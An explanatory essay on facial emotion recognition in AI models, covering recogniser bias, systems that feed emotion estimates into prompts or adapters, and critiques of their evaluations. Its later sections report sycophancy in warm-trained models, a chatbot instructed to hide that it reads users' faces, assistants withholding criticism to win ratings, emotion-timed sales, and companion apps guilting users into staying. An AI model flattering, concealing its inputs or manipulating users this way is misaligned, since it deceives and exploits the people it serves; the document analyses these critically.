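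A third cause is the shape of the face at rest. Some people have low brows or a mouth that turns down, and a program can mistake these for movements. Many older people, for example, always have the crease between the brows that AU4 can produce. Khan and Stinson's figures for neutral faces fit this explanation, although they would also fit a program that had learned a racial stereotype. *Automated facial coding software outperforms people in recognizing neutral faces as neutral* reports that FaceReader did better than human judges on standardised photographs, in which the subjects hold a neutral expression for the camera. Such faces are easier to read than the slack face of someone who has been working on a layout for two hours.

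### Faces that move differently

Some people's faces move differently for medical or neurological reasons. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used motion capture to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness. They mapped every recording onto one standard face to reduce the effect of differences in face shape. The autistic participants showed anger more with the mouth and less with the brows, and their smiles were smaller and did not reach the eyes. Alexithymia, or difficulty identifying one's own feelings, separately predicted angry and happy expressions that were harder to tell apart.

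*Hidden social and emotional competencies in autism spectrum disorders* found that autistic participants lowered their brows in surprise, while the comparison group did not. If both results hold outside the laboratory, a lowered brow would be a poor sign of anger in an autistic designer, because it might be missing when she was angry and present when she was only surprised. Neither result shows how often a recogniser misreads autistic people. There is also little research on the subject. *Positive, negative, neutral—or unknown?* cites a review that found only 37 articles on autistic people's expressions from 1967 to 2017, with between 4 and 54 autistic participants each.

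Facial paralysis has a clearer effect. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* reports that a program correctly identified 23.9% of the expressions in pictures of 45 patients, not far above the 16.7% expected from guessing among six expressions. According to *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis*, about 20% to 30% of patients never fully recover, and one facial movement can then trigger another involuntarily. The people they talk to see negative emotions in them even when they smile, and a program trained on observers' labels could learn the same mistake.

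People with facial paralysis have feelings that their faces cannot show. In *Abnormal Emotional Processing and Emotional Experience*, 16 people with facial nerve paralysis rated pleasant pictures more positively than 17 healthy people did. Parkinson's disease causes a similar mismatch because it often reduces facial movement, a symptom called hypomimia or masked face. A recogniser would probably label such a person neutral or sad regardless of how they felt.

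Some researchers try to detect depression itself. *FAIR_XAI* reports that on one set of laboratory recordings, Qwen2-VL produced 16 false positives and one false negative, while Phi-3.5-Vision produced 12 false positives and six false negatives. Both models' results differed by gender and by race. On a second collection, Phi-3.5-Vision was 78.6% accurate from words alone, and adding the other signals, including the face, raised its accuracy only to 80.4%.

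Knowing about a disability can also bias an estimate of someone's emotions when no camera is involved. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), the language model Llama 405B was asked to identify 135 emotions while playing people from different groups. When it played a physically disabled person, it answered "frustration" for 26.5% of the emotions.

### Bias tests that do not measure emotion recognition

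Some widely discussed results concern judgements from faces other than emotion. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) introduced GRAS, a benchmark in which vision-language models answer whether a person in a photograph has each of 100 personality traits. They deliberately left out words like "happy" and "angry", which a viewer might judge from the picture. All five models had bias scores of at least 98 out of 100, and they tended to attribute negative traits to people with darker skin.

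The GRAS score counts how many traits show a statistically significant difference between groups, not how large the differences are. Each trait gets five chances to count, one for each wording of the question, so an unbiased model would score between 5 and 23 by chance rather than 0. The models score far above that, but a score of 98 does not mean that 98% of their answers are biased. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found a related bias in GPT-4o. When asked which of several faces looked more competent, it picked the one that human ratings would predict 87.8% of the time, compared with 62.7% for people.

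In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) examined a collection of billions of captioned web images that developers use to train image generators. In a sample of about 80,000 faces, anger was associated with men and happiness with women. But the researchers labelled the expressions with an emotion recogniser that matches AffectNet's labels only 66.4% of the time. If the recogniser tends to mislabel men's faces as angry, it would have produced some of the association.

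### What the remedies leave unsolved

Adding pictures of a neglected group to the training data can help a great deal. In the facial palsy study, training on patients' faces raised accuracy from 23.9% to 66.6%, though it remained lower for severe paralysis (61.7%) than for mild (72.2%). However, FaceReader's East Asian model did not close the gap that Li, Yeh and Huang measured, and Hosseini and colleagues cite several studies in which unfair results persisted after researchers had corrected the data. Balance is also hard to achieve, because a dataset can contain as many older people as young ones and still have almost no older people who look afraid.

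More pictures do not help if the labels are biased. Khan and Stinson recommend collecting many labels per face from a diverse group of annotators, but admit that this is very difficult at the scale of these datasets. Averaging these labels removes individual quirks but preserves any stereotype that most annotators share. A check used on text avoids part of this problem. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) swaps the gender in a caption without changing anything else, including the emotion label, so any change in the model's answer must come from the gender. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on the swapped captions to make it less sensitive to gender. This is harder to do with faces, because changing a face's apparent gender or race can also alter its expression.

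A personal baseline works best for correcting misread resting faces. If the program compares the designer with her own neutral face, it stops counting a permanent crease between her brows as a frown. But an autistic user who shows anger with the mouth would still have to report their feelings many times before the program could learn this pattern. A baseline helps least when the face barely moves, because there is little change to detect. Software can even fail to locate the facial features of people with facial palsy. In *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, the researchers had to correct by hand the points that their software placed on patients' faces.

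The program can also decline to answer when it is unsure. Multimodal models are bad at this. Khazaie and colleagues asked eight of them questions that could not be answered from a picture, and the weakest model answered 99% of them anyway. A developer could set a cutoff, for example by ignoring any emotion score below 80%, but this works only if the program is less confident when it is wrong. A program that has learned to associate a group with anger may be confidently wrong about that group.

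Emotion recognition programs can also abstain more often for some groups than for others. In Li, Yeh and Huang's main comparison, DeepFace returned no result for nine pictures, all of Taiwanese faces. The researchers left these pictures out of the accuracy figures, as is common, so the score did not reflect these failures. With an 80% rule, an assistant would adapt mostly to users whose faces resemble its training pictures. A fair test would have to report how often the assistant abstains for each group as well as how often it is wrong.

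## How an emotion estimate changes an assistant's reply

The simplest way to use an emotion estimate is to write it into the prompt of an ordinary language model. A developer can also train a voice model to accept the estimate as a pair of numbers and adjust its words and tone to match, or use the estimate to alter the model while it is still producing an answer. Only the last method lets the assistant react to a silent frown before the user types or speaks again.

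### Writing the estimate into the prompt

*Empathic Prompting* (Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2025) adds an estimate of the user's emotion, taken from their face, to the prompt. The prompt is the text a language model receives before it answers, including the developer's standing instructions. FaceReader analyses the webcam video, and once a second a program records the strongest emotion, its intensity, and the latest valence and arousal. When the user sends a message, the server picks the most frequent emotion from the last three seconds of records and averages the numbers recorded with it. For someone who writes about feeling overwhelmed, the model might receive "sad", an intensity of 0.62, a valence of −0.3 and an arousal of 0.7, followed by the message.

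Under the standing instructions, the model should use energetic, encouraging language when valence is above 0.6, a calm, reassuring tone when valence is below −0.6, and shorter sentences when arousal is above 0.6. If the face and the words agree, the model should remark on it, and if they disagree, it should mention this gently and ask a question. For example, if the designer typed "Great, thanks" while scowling, the assistant might reply that it also sensed some tension and ask whether something was on her mind.

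The system only uses the user's face from just before they press "send". Stacchio and colleagues chose this window because people in their first trials often kept a neutral face while reading and typing, and became more expressive as they finished a message. That may suit a conversation about feelings, but the designer frowns when the draft appears, and if she then types for ten seconds, the window misses that frown. If she frowns at her own spelling for the last two seconds before sending, two of the three records may show anger, and the model then receives "anger".

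A model may also fail to follow its standing instructions. Stacchio and colleagues tested four downloadable models on 21 invented exchanges, with another language model as the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on both empathy (0.94 out of 1) and following the instructions (0.66), but the second score was still below the researchers' pass mark of 0.8. DeepSeek-R1 also took 23 seconds on average to answer because it reasons at length first, so the expression it responds to is out of date by the time the reply is complete.

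The researchers built their prototype on DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on five colleagues from their laboratory, who looked at emotionally charged pictures and then chatted with it about them for five minutes. The five rated the chatbot as likeable and competent, but gave low ratings for how relaxed they felt. None of them used the chatbot without the face data, so it is unclear from the ratings what that data contributed.

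In one conversation, a wrong estimate affected how the model interpreted the user. The user wrote about being moved, but FaceReader reported anger at an intensity of 0.65. The researchers suspect that empathy had tensed the muscle that lowers the brows. The user's words kept the model from treating the user as hostile, but it still took the anger reading as a sign of underlying emotional tension.

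In *Supplementary Materials for “Affect-Aware Human-Agent Conversations”*, Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues describe a follow-up experiment that added the missing comparison. Each participant talked to two versions of the chatbot, one of which received only text. The combined questionnaire scores did not differ significantly between the versions. The face-aware version had a good chance to stand out, because its instructions told the model to give the detected emotions central weight and emphasise them strongly. They also told the model never to reveal that it was receiving facial data. The test could still have missed a small benefit.

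The follow-up's rule for disagreements would be risky for the designer. If the face looked negative and the words were positive or neutral, the model had to treat the user as filtering an emotion and base the depth of its empathy on the face. A person who lowers their brows in concentration and writes politely would meet both conditions.

### Describing movements instead of emotions

The prompt can also describe what the face did and leave its meaning open. Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026), in *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*, did this for a tutor that explains school problems. Their program estimates the strength of eight action units on a scale from 0 to 5. For each one it subtracts a personal baseline, the level that the student's own face exceeds in 80% of frames, and then takes the highest value in the clip. Fixed thresholds turn the result into a phrase:

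| Movement | "Slightly" | "Moderately" | "Strongly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU1 or AU2, raises eyebrows | 1.5–2.0 | 2.0–2.8 | above 2.8 |
| AU4, knits eyebrows | 1.0–1.6 | 1.6–2.8 | above 2.8 |
| AU5, widens eyes | 0.8–1.5 | 1.5–2.2 | above 2.2 |
| AU12, smiles | 1.0–1.6 | 1.6–2.8 | above 2.8 |

The program turns an AU12 value of 1.7 into "moderately smiles" and joins the phrases with "and" when several movements pass their thresholds. The tutor model then has to use the whole conversation to work out what knitted eyebrows mean at this point in the explanation. This avoids labeling concentration as an emotion from a list that doesn't include it.

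Feng and colleagues set the thresholds by discussing them and trying the system on themselves. The phrases also lose information. Because the program keeps only the peak of each movement, a brief twitch counts as much as a long scowl. The eight movements don't include AU24, so the program would miss the designer's pressed lips and tell the model only that she knits her eyebrows. The program sets a movement to zero when a hand covers that part of the face or the head turns too far, so a face hidden for the whole clip looks the same as a calm one.

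The researchers compared four tutors. One received only text, one received text with the phrases, one received a random frame from the video, and one received the frame with the strongest movements. They built each tutor on three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and ran 320 five-turn conversations for each model, 960 in total. The student was also a language model. At each turn it chose one of 20 to 25 video clips of one real person imitating expressions on request, and it usually wrote nothing. All four tutors answered the same conversation history, one sentence at a time.

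Five people then ranked the four replies for 100 turns per model, mainly on how well each reply showed awareness of the state visible in the student's face and responded to it. A preference for one tutor over another counted as +1, a tie as 0 and the opposite preference as −1. On this scale, the tutor with phrases beat the text-only tutor by 0.35 with GPT-5.1, 0.51 with Claude and 0.17 with Gemini. These figures appear to leave out turns on which the raters had no overall preference. If those turns count as zero, the margins shrink to about 0.21, 0.37 and 0.09.

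The text-only tutor had no information about the face, so it could respond to the face only by luck. The result therefore shows that the information in the phrases reached the replies. Developers need to know this, but it falls well short of showing that students would be better off, and nobody measured learning. Raters also found the replies with phrases clearer and more effective as teaching, by smaller margins (0.12 to 0.23). An AI judge agreed for GPT-5.1 but not for the other two models.

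Feng and colleagues told the two tutors that used action units to think carefully about the student's expression and never ignore it, but they didn't give this instruction to the text-only and random-frame tutors. Some of the advantage of the strongest frame over a random one may come from the instruction rather than the choice of frame. Giving every tutor the same instruction, and giving one of them phrases from a different student, would separate the two effects.

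The simulation also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because the artificial student always picked an expression to match its supposed state. Real people's faces, as the studies of scowling suggest, often show nothing or something else. The raters were outsiders, and they knew that the project aimed to build empathetic tutors. In *SENSE-7* (2025), 109 office workers rated the empathy of a chatbot's replies in 695 of their own conversations, and their judgements were highly individual, so a student may be irritated by a reply that all five observers agree on.

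Phrases take less processing than pictures, because even a small image can multiply the model's input per turn by between 1.3 and more than 6. Raters preferred the phrases with GPT-5.1 but the strongest frame with Claude, and found no clear difference with Gemini.

### Training a voice model on valence and arousal

Ordinary language models aren't specifically trained to adjust their replies to a number such as "valence −0.4" in the prompt. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a voice model to respond to such numbers consistently. It starts from GLM-4-Voice, which converts speech into a sequence of sound units, continues the sequence with units for its own reply, and turns those back into sound. The estimate still appears as a line in the system prompt, with valence and arousal each between −1 and +1.

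The researchers gave 12 emotions fixed positions on the map, such as valence −0.85 and arousal +0.85 for anger, and −0.15 and −0.75 for tiredness. They then used other models to generate the text and speech for about 18,000 exchanges. For 6,000 of these, they paired each of 500 neutral questions, spoken in a neutral voice, with 12 replies, one for each emotion. The question sounds the same every time, so during training the model can predict the right reply only by using the valence and arousal values. For a third of the other non-neutral examples, they left these values out so that the model would also work without a camera.

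The model's answer to the same question depends on the emotion estimate. When asked in a neutral voice what people do on a rainy day, it suggests a dance party if the estimate is excitement. If the estimate is anger, it first sympathises with someone who is "already carrying so much", then suggests a book or a film. Across many replies, higher arousal also correlated with higher pitch (0.40), more varied pitch (0.46) and faster speech (0.29) in the model's voice. Another system, *RE-LLM*, feeds the emotion dimensions into a speech model as lists of numbers instead of text. On one dataset, it improved the emotional reaction score by about 15% over a text-only model.

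Sympatheia can use any sensor whose output fits on the map. A face program that gives probabilities for labels needs one more step, a weighted average of the positions. Take the earlier example of a face scored as 51% angry, 31% neutral and 19% happy. Neutral is at zero on both scales and happiness is at +0.85 and +0.35, so:

valence = 0.51 × (−0.85) + 0.19 × 0.85 = −0.27

arousal = 0.51 × 0.85 + 0.19 × 0.35 = 0.50

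Dindar and colleagues argue that averaging preserves the program's uncertainty. But averaging can also produce a state that no evidence indicated. Of the 12 emotions, the nearest to this point is "anxious", at −0.40 and +0.65, which was not one of the face program's labels. The designer would be angry, calm or happy, but the assistant would speak to her as if she were worried.

To test the whole system, ten volunteers each recorded five neutral questions seven times, acting a different emotion or a neutral state each time. The system estimated valence and arousal from up to ten video frames and produced one reply with the estimate and another without it. The researchers told an AI judge which emotion the speaker was acting, and it gave the replies with the estimate an average score of 3.39 out of 5, compared with 1.98 for those without it.

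The judge's instructions largely explain the gap. Under them, a reply that ignores the stated emotion and treats the user as neutral gets the lowest score. Without the estimate, the model received a neutral question and had little basis for replying any other way. The volunteers were only acting, so a plain answer might have suited them well, but nobody asked them. Like the tutoring study, the test shows that the estimate affects the reply.

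In a separate test, Dindar and colleagues added random errors to both numbers and had the judge score replies to neutral speech. The average score was 4.32 with no error, 3.79 with a typical error of 0.1 on each scale, and 3.30 with a typical error of 0.5. They interpret this as tolerance for sensing errors. But an error of 0.5 is enough to turn anger into frustration or neutral into anxious, and the score was still far above the 1.88 that the model got for neutral speech with no numbers. The judge may have rewarded emotional replies even when the emotion was somewhat off.

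A test with twenty human listeners gave better evidence. They heard neutral questions, read which emotion the user was feeling, and rated how well each reply suited it. Sympatheia averaged 3.86 out of 5, against 3.32 for the best of six other voice models and 2.23 for the model it was built from. So the training helps when the emotion estimate is right. Sympatheia's lowest rating was 2.71, for users whose stated emotion was neutral. That figure is based on only a handful of ratings, but neutral is probably the most common state of someone working on a poster.

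### Changing course in mid-reply

A reader can stop following a long answer early on, while the text continues. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) tracks the reader's face as the text appears and can change the style of the rest of the answer. It is the most complete attempt so far to adapt a reply to the user's facial expression without the user typing anything.

A network first turns the last ten webcam frames into probabilities for seven labels, Ekman's six emotions plus neutral. None of these is much use for deciding how to explain something, so Aura converts them into scores for four states: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored. It takes the conversion from DAiSEE, a collection of more than 9,000 short videos that annotators had rated for those states from 0 to 3. The weight that links anger to confusion, for example, is

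(sum of confusion rating × anger probability) ÷ (sum of anger probability)

over all the videos. If the videos that looked angry to the network had an average confusion rating of 1.5, then anger adds to the confusion score with a weight of 1.5. The new labels suit the task better, but they inherit the errors of the old ones, because everything still passes through the seven emotions.

Aura then smooths the scores over time in a way that responds faster to sharp increases than to decreases. A new reading normally has a weight of 0.2, but if it is more than 1.4 times the running value, it has a weight of 0.5. For example, if confusion stands at 0.20 and the next reading is 0.60, the running value rises to 0.40. If the reading then drops back to 0.20, the running value falls only to 0.36.

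### Updating a belief about the user

Aura keeps a belief, which is a probability for each of the four states, and revises it with every reading rather than treating any one reading as the truth. Engineers call this framework a partially observable Markov decision process because the program has to act even though it can't observe the true state directly.

For a simpler example, suppose the designer is either confused or not, and the assistant starts with a 0.30 belief that the designer is confused. It then gets a reading that occurs 60% of the time when people are confused and 20% of the time when they are not. The assistant multiplies each belief by the matching percentage, then divides each result by their total so that the beliefs add up to 1.

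| | Confused | Not confused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |
| After multiplying by 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Belief after one reading | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1 |
| After multiplying by 0.6 and 0.2 again | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Belief after two readings | 0.79 | 0.21 | 1 |

Two moderately informative readings have taken the assistant from doubt to fair confidence. Before each reading, Aura also allows for the chance that the user's state has changed since the last one. If people switched between these two states 10% of the time, the final belief would barely change, from 0.794 to 0.786. The allowance matters more over many readings, because it gradually reduces the weight of old evidence.

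The calculation assumes that the second reading is new evidence, which is rarely true of neighbouring video frames. At 30 frames a second, two successive frames show almost the same face in the same light. If the designer has lowered her brows to read the small type, the program will mistake her frown for confusion in every frame. Each reading in the example triples the odds of confusion, so treating ten frames as independent readings would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and raise the belief from 0.30 to 0.99996 in a third of a second. Because the assistant has seen only one frown, its belief should be nearer 0.56.

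To avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly, a developer can count each frown once, use readings several seconds apart, or give each frame a fraction of its normal weight. Aura is vulnerable to this overcounting because each estimate draws on ten frames, and successive estimates share nine of them if the window moves one frame at a time. Schuchert and Holz require persistent evidence and wait at least three seconds between style changes. These rules keep the text from switching rapidly between styles, but they do not correct a belief that is too strong.

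The percentages also need to be accurate. There are too few recordings of real users to learn them from, so Schuchert and Holz had GPT-4o generate 24,929 learning sessions with hidden states and noisy readings, and estimated the percentages from those. Aura's figure for how often a confused person looks confused therefore comes partly from GPT-4o. If real faces show confusion less reliably than in the generated sessions, every update is too large.

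### Choosing a style and switching to it

Aura can carry on as before, use an analogy, give a concrete example, summarise, use simpler language, or take a more supportive tone. A precomputed table lists the long-run value of each action in each user state, based on rewards for engagement, penalties for the other states, and a small penalty for intervening. For each action, Aura multiplies the value in each state by its estimated probability of that state and adds the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

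To continue the two-state example, suppose that giving an example is worth 6 if the designer is confused and −4 if she is not, because it wastes her time. Carrying on is worth −2 if she is confused and 3 if she is not. (All four values are invented.)

| Belief that she is confused | Expected value of giving an example | Expected value of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.56 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
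| 0.79 | 3.9 | −1.0 |

The assistant should carry on at the start and switch after the first reading, when its belief passes the break-even point of about 0.47. If the penalty for an unwanted example were 10 instead of 4, the break-even point would rise to 0.62, and the assistant would wait for the second reading. A developer who thinks users dislike interruptions can therefore raise this penalty to make the system more cautious without changing the emotion recognition.

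Aura's method, QMDP, calculates as if all uncertainty about the user would disappear after the next step, so it assigns no value to an action that only gathers information. A system that uses QMDP will not ask the designer whether she is confused, however uncertain its estimate is, and none of Aura's six actions is a question.

Once Aura has chosen a style, it has to change how the language model writes. It uses LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model alone. (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation.) For each layer of the network, an adapter adds a correction:

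output = Wx + 2 × BAx

Here x is the layer's input, W is the original table of weights, and A and B are two much smaller tables. A typical W in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Aura uses has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At the size Schuchert and Holz chose, A and B together have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Swapping one adapter for another takes under ten milliseconds.

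Aura switches adapters only at the end of a sentence and keeps the model's record of the conversation so far, so the next sentence continues the same explanation in a different style. Each adapter learned its style from 500 educational answers that a model had rewritten, for example with an analogy or in shorter sentences. For the supportive adapter, the instructions were to acknowledge the difficulty indirectly and never mention feelings, so a wrong estimate is less jarring than if the assistant told the designer that she seems tense.

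The styles differ in quality. An AI judge rated each adapter on nine abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions. The unmodified model averaged 3.88 out of 5, and four adapters matched or slightly exceeded that score, but the one for simpler language averaged 3.54. An assistant that mistakes concentration for confusion might therefore give a capable user a simpler and worse answer.

The designer's frown lasts two seconds, but Aura needs persistent evidence before it acts and must then wait for the sentence to end. By the time the style changes, she may have resolved whatever made her frown.

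### Aura's results and what may have caused them

Schuchert and Holz tested Aura on 20 people, mostly students, with an average age of 26. Each person used Aura, GPT-4o and the unmodified Llama 3 model in a balanced order. The 18 topics included the difference between two kinds of statistical error. For each topic, participants saw an example, rated their understanding from 1 to 7, and questioned the chatbot until they felt ready. They then classified four new cases and rated their understanding again.

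| | Aura | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the chatbot | 73 s | 93 s | 100 s |
| Learning gain | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Correct classifications | 89.3% | 90.4% | 89.8% |
| Ranked first by | 11 people | 4 people | 5 people |

The clearest result was in the time participants spent, which differed significantly across the three systems overall. They spent 21% less time with Aura than with GPT-4o. Their accuracy was about the same with all three, so working faster does not seem to have led to more mistakes, although scores near 90% leave little room to detect a difference.

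"Learning gain" here measures how much people felt they had learned, as the rise in their self-rated understanding divided by the largest possible rise. Someone who goes from 3 to 5 on the seven-point scale has gained 2 out of a possible 4, or 0.5. The three systems did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.167). Aura scored higher than Llama 3 in a direct comparison (p = 0.028), but that is weak evidence without a significant overall result.

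The preference for Aura is moderately strong. If people had ranked the systems at random, Aura would have come first for 11 or more of the 20 only about 4% of the time. Participants also reported less frustration and confusion with Aura, but those differences were small and not statistically significant, a weak result for a system designed to detect and relieve both.

These results don't show that reading the face helped. Aura's adapters summarise, simplify and give examples, and participants might have liked those styles regardless of when they appeared. Several praised Aura for being concise, while complaints about GPT-4o included overwhelming detail. All three systems displayed text at the same fixed speed, with a delay of 0.05 per character. If the delay is in seconds, Aura's 20-second advantage over GPT-4o equals about 400 characters, or one short paragraph, so shorter answers alone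 could account for it.

Schuchert and Holz did not test the parts separately, arguing that Aura without any one of them is just the ordinary model. But they could have kept every part running and replaced only the signal, for instance by using readings recorded from one participant's face to drive the adapters for another. The second participant would then get the same kinds of changes, equally often, at moments unrelated to their own face. If Aura did better with each person's own readings, the sensing would explain the difference. If the two versions did equally well, the camera would be unnecessary.

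The researchers also do not report how often Aura used each style, or whether its estimates of confusion matched participants' own ratings. No participant noticed the style changing mid-reply, which could mean that the switches were smooth or that there were few of them.

The tasks had right answers, and Schuchert and Holz acknowledge that open-ended work might be different. A student who wants to tell two statistical errors apart usually benefits from a quicker explanation. The designer may want three long, contradictory suggestions for her poster, and may frown while happily reading them. An assistant that shortens its replies whenever she shows effort could be worse for her than one that never looks at her face, and she could ask either one for shorter answers.

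## Flattery, persuasion and manipulation through inferred feelings

If the designer is discouraged about her poster, and the assistant correctly estimates that she is "sad" and becomes gentler with her, its reply can still be worse than it would have been with the camera off. It might agree with something false, leave out a fault she needed to hear about, or use her low mood to sell her something. Better emotion recognition would not prevent any of this, and it would make the selling easier.

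### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a model friendlier makes it less accurate. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten conversations. Then they asked the original and warm versions trivia and medical questions, questions built around common falsehoods, and questions about conspiracy theories.

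The warm versions were wrong more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average, which is well below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Most warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the problem. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models will say that coughing does not stop a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

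The researchers also added sentences to the questions, such as a remark about the user's feelings or a wrong guess ("I think the answer is London" in a question about the capital of France). The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| The user is sad | 11.9 points |
| The user looks up to the model | 5.2 points |
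| The user states a false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These figures come from several separate analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. Sadness clearly worsened the results, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. Agreeing with a user's false belief is an example of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy.

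As a check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher, which suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, caused the increase in errors. Telling a model to be warm in its instructions had a weaker and less consistent effect, but it still raised error rates by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 points in Llama-70b when the user held a false belief.

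A system that writes an emotion estimate into the prompt can tell the model both that the user is sad and that it should be reassuring. This resembles the worst conditions in the study, except that users there typed out their sadness. Nobody has measured whether a webcam estimate such as "sad, 0.62" has the same effect.

The decline blamed on warmth may also have another cause, at least in small models. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. They trained one version of each model on warm replies and another on ChatGPT's original replies. On the four tests that the two studies share, the warm versions averaged 0.56, 0.62 and 0.58 out of 1, and the versions trained on the original replies averaged 0.55, 0.62 and 0.51. Warm training was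 therefore no worse than ordinary training on the same conversations. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the mismatch between chatty training data and exam-like tests.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on larger models, and the smallest model they trained, Llama-8b, was the only one whose general knowledge suffered. In a small model, this loss of general knowledge may hide the effect of warmth. The companies have since replaced all the commercial models in both studies, so the size of the effect in current assistants is unknown.

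Instructions seem to preserve a model's factual accuracy better than they prevent flattery. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it kept its accuracy. But even with their best prompt, it gave the sycophantic answer to 89% of the questions designed to elicit one.

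They also added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 test questions. The models became somewhat more honest, which is evidence against the idea that emotion always leads to flattery. Their medical reasoning mostly got worse. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering. An assistant that correctly detects a user's distress could likewise become too cautious to be useful.

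### What counts as manipulation

Training can produce flattery that nobody wanted, but manipulation is a more serious charge. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement, and coercion removes the acceptable alternatives. A manipulator leaves the alternatives in place but exploits a weakness in how the person thinks or feels to steer the choice towards the manipulator's own ends, so the definition bears directly on inferred feelings. A true statement at the right moment can be enough. Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), likewise requires that the influence be covert and target a vulnerability in the person's decision-making.

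One of their cases is close to emotion recognition. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about advertising to teenagers as young as fourteen. According to the newspaper, Facebook could work out from posts, pictures and online activity when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook replied that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target advertisements.

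### One frown, three uses

The definition can be tried out on the designer's frown. Suppose the assistant's estimate, "frustrated", is right.

The assistant might respond to the frown by shortening an explanation of colour contrast from five paragraphs to two. She doesn't know the camera caused this, so the influence is covert. But it exploits no weakness and serves her own aim of finishing the poster, so by this definition it isn't manipulation. The secrecy is still a problem, because she can't correct a misreading she doesn't know about. The case would also look worse if the company mainly wanted to save on computing and used her frown as a pretext.

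Or the assistant might leave out a criticism because of the frown. It has detected that the festival date is too small to read from across a street, but it doesn't mention this because she looks discouraged, and she sends the poster to the printer. The influence is covert, because she has no way of knowing there was a criticism. Whether it exploits a vulnerability depends on the developer's purpose. The omission is closer to a white lie if the developer wanted to spare her feelings. But if the developer trained the assistant to earn high ratings, the omission exploits her dislike of criticism to get one, which fits the definition.

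The reply would be worded the same whatever its purpose, and it may have had no purpose. A model trained on ratings can learn to drop criticism without anybody planning it, and it is unclear whether a training process has "ends" in the sense the definition needs. The designer is left with an unreadable date in every case. To judge a reply like this, it is more useful to ask what the assistant would have told her if her face had been neutral.

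The assistant could also use her frown to time a sale. After a third failed draft, it offers her a paid plan with a better image generator. This meets every part of the definition of manipulation, because she isn't told why the offer came now, the timing relies on her being worn down, and the company profits. A defender could answer that a good shop assistant also steps in when a customer looks stuck, and that the better generator might solve her problem. That defence works if calm users with the same problem get the same offer at the same price, but then the company doesn't need to detect the frown. If the assistant told her "You look frustrated, so here is an offer", the reason would no longer be hidden and the offer wouldn't be manipulation in this sense, though many people would still object.

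Selling of this kind can be profitable even when the estimate is usually wrong. In the earlier worked example, the designer was angry 5% of the time overall and 16% of the time when scowling. Suppose that angry people accept an offer 4% of the time and everyone else 2% of the time (invented figures). An offer then succeeds 2.1% of the time at a random moment and 2.3% of the time after a scowl, which is about a tenth more often, even though five out of six scowls have nothing to do with anger. Errors matter less here than when the system is trying to help, because a badly timed offer costs the company very little, whereas a needless apology irritates the user. Inaccuracy is therefore a good reason not to use emotion recognition to help people, but it does little to protect them from sellers who use it.

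### Keeping people from leaving

The best evidence on emotional timing comes from companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the app and then send a preset farewell, 200 times for each of six apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt, a hint of something left unsaid, or a refusal to let the user go, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers built around wellbeing, never used these tactics.

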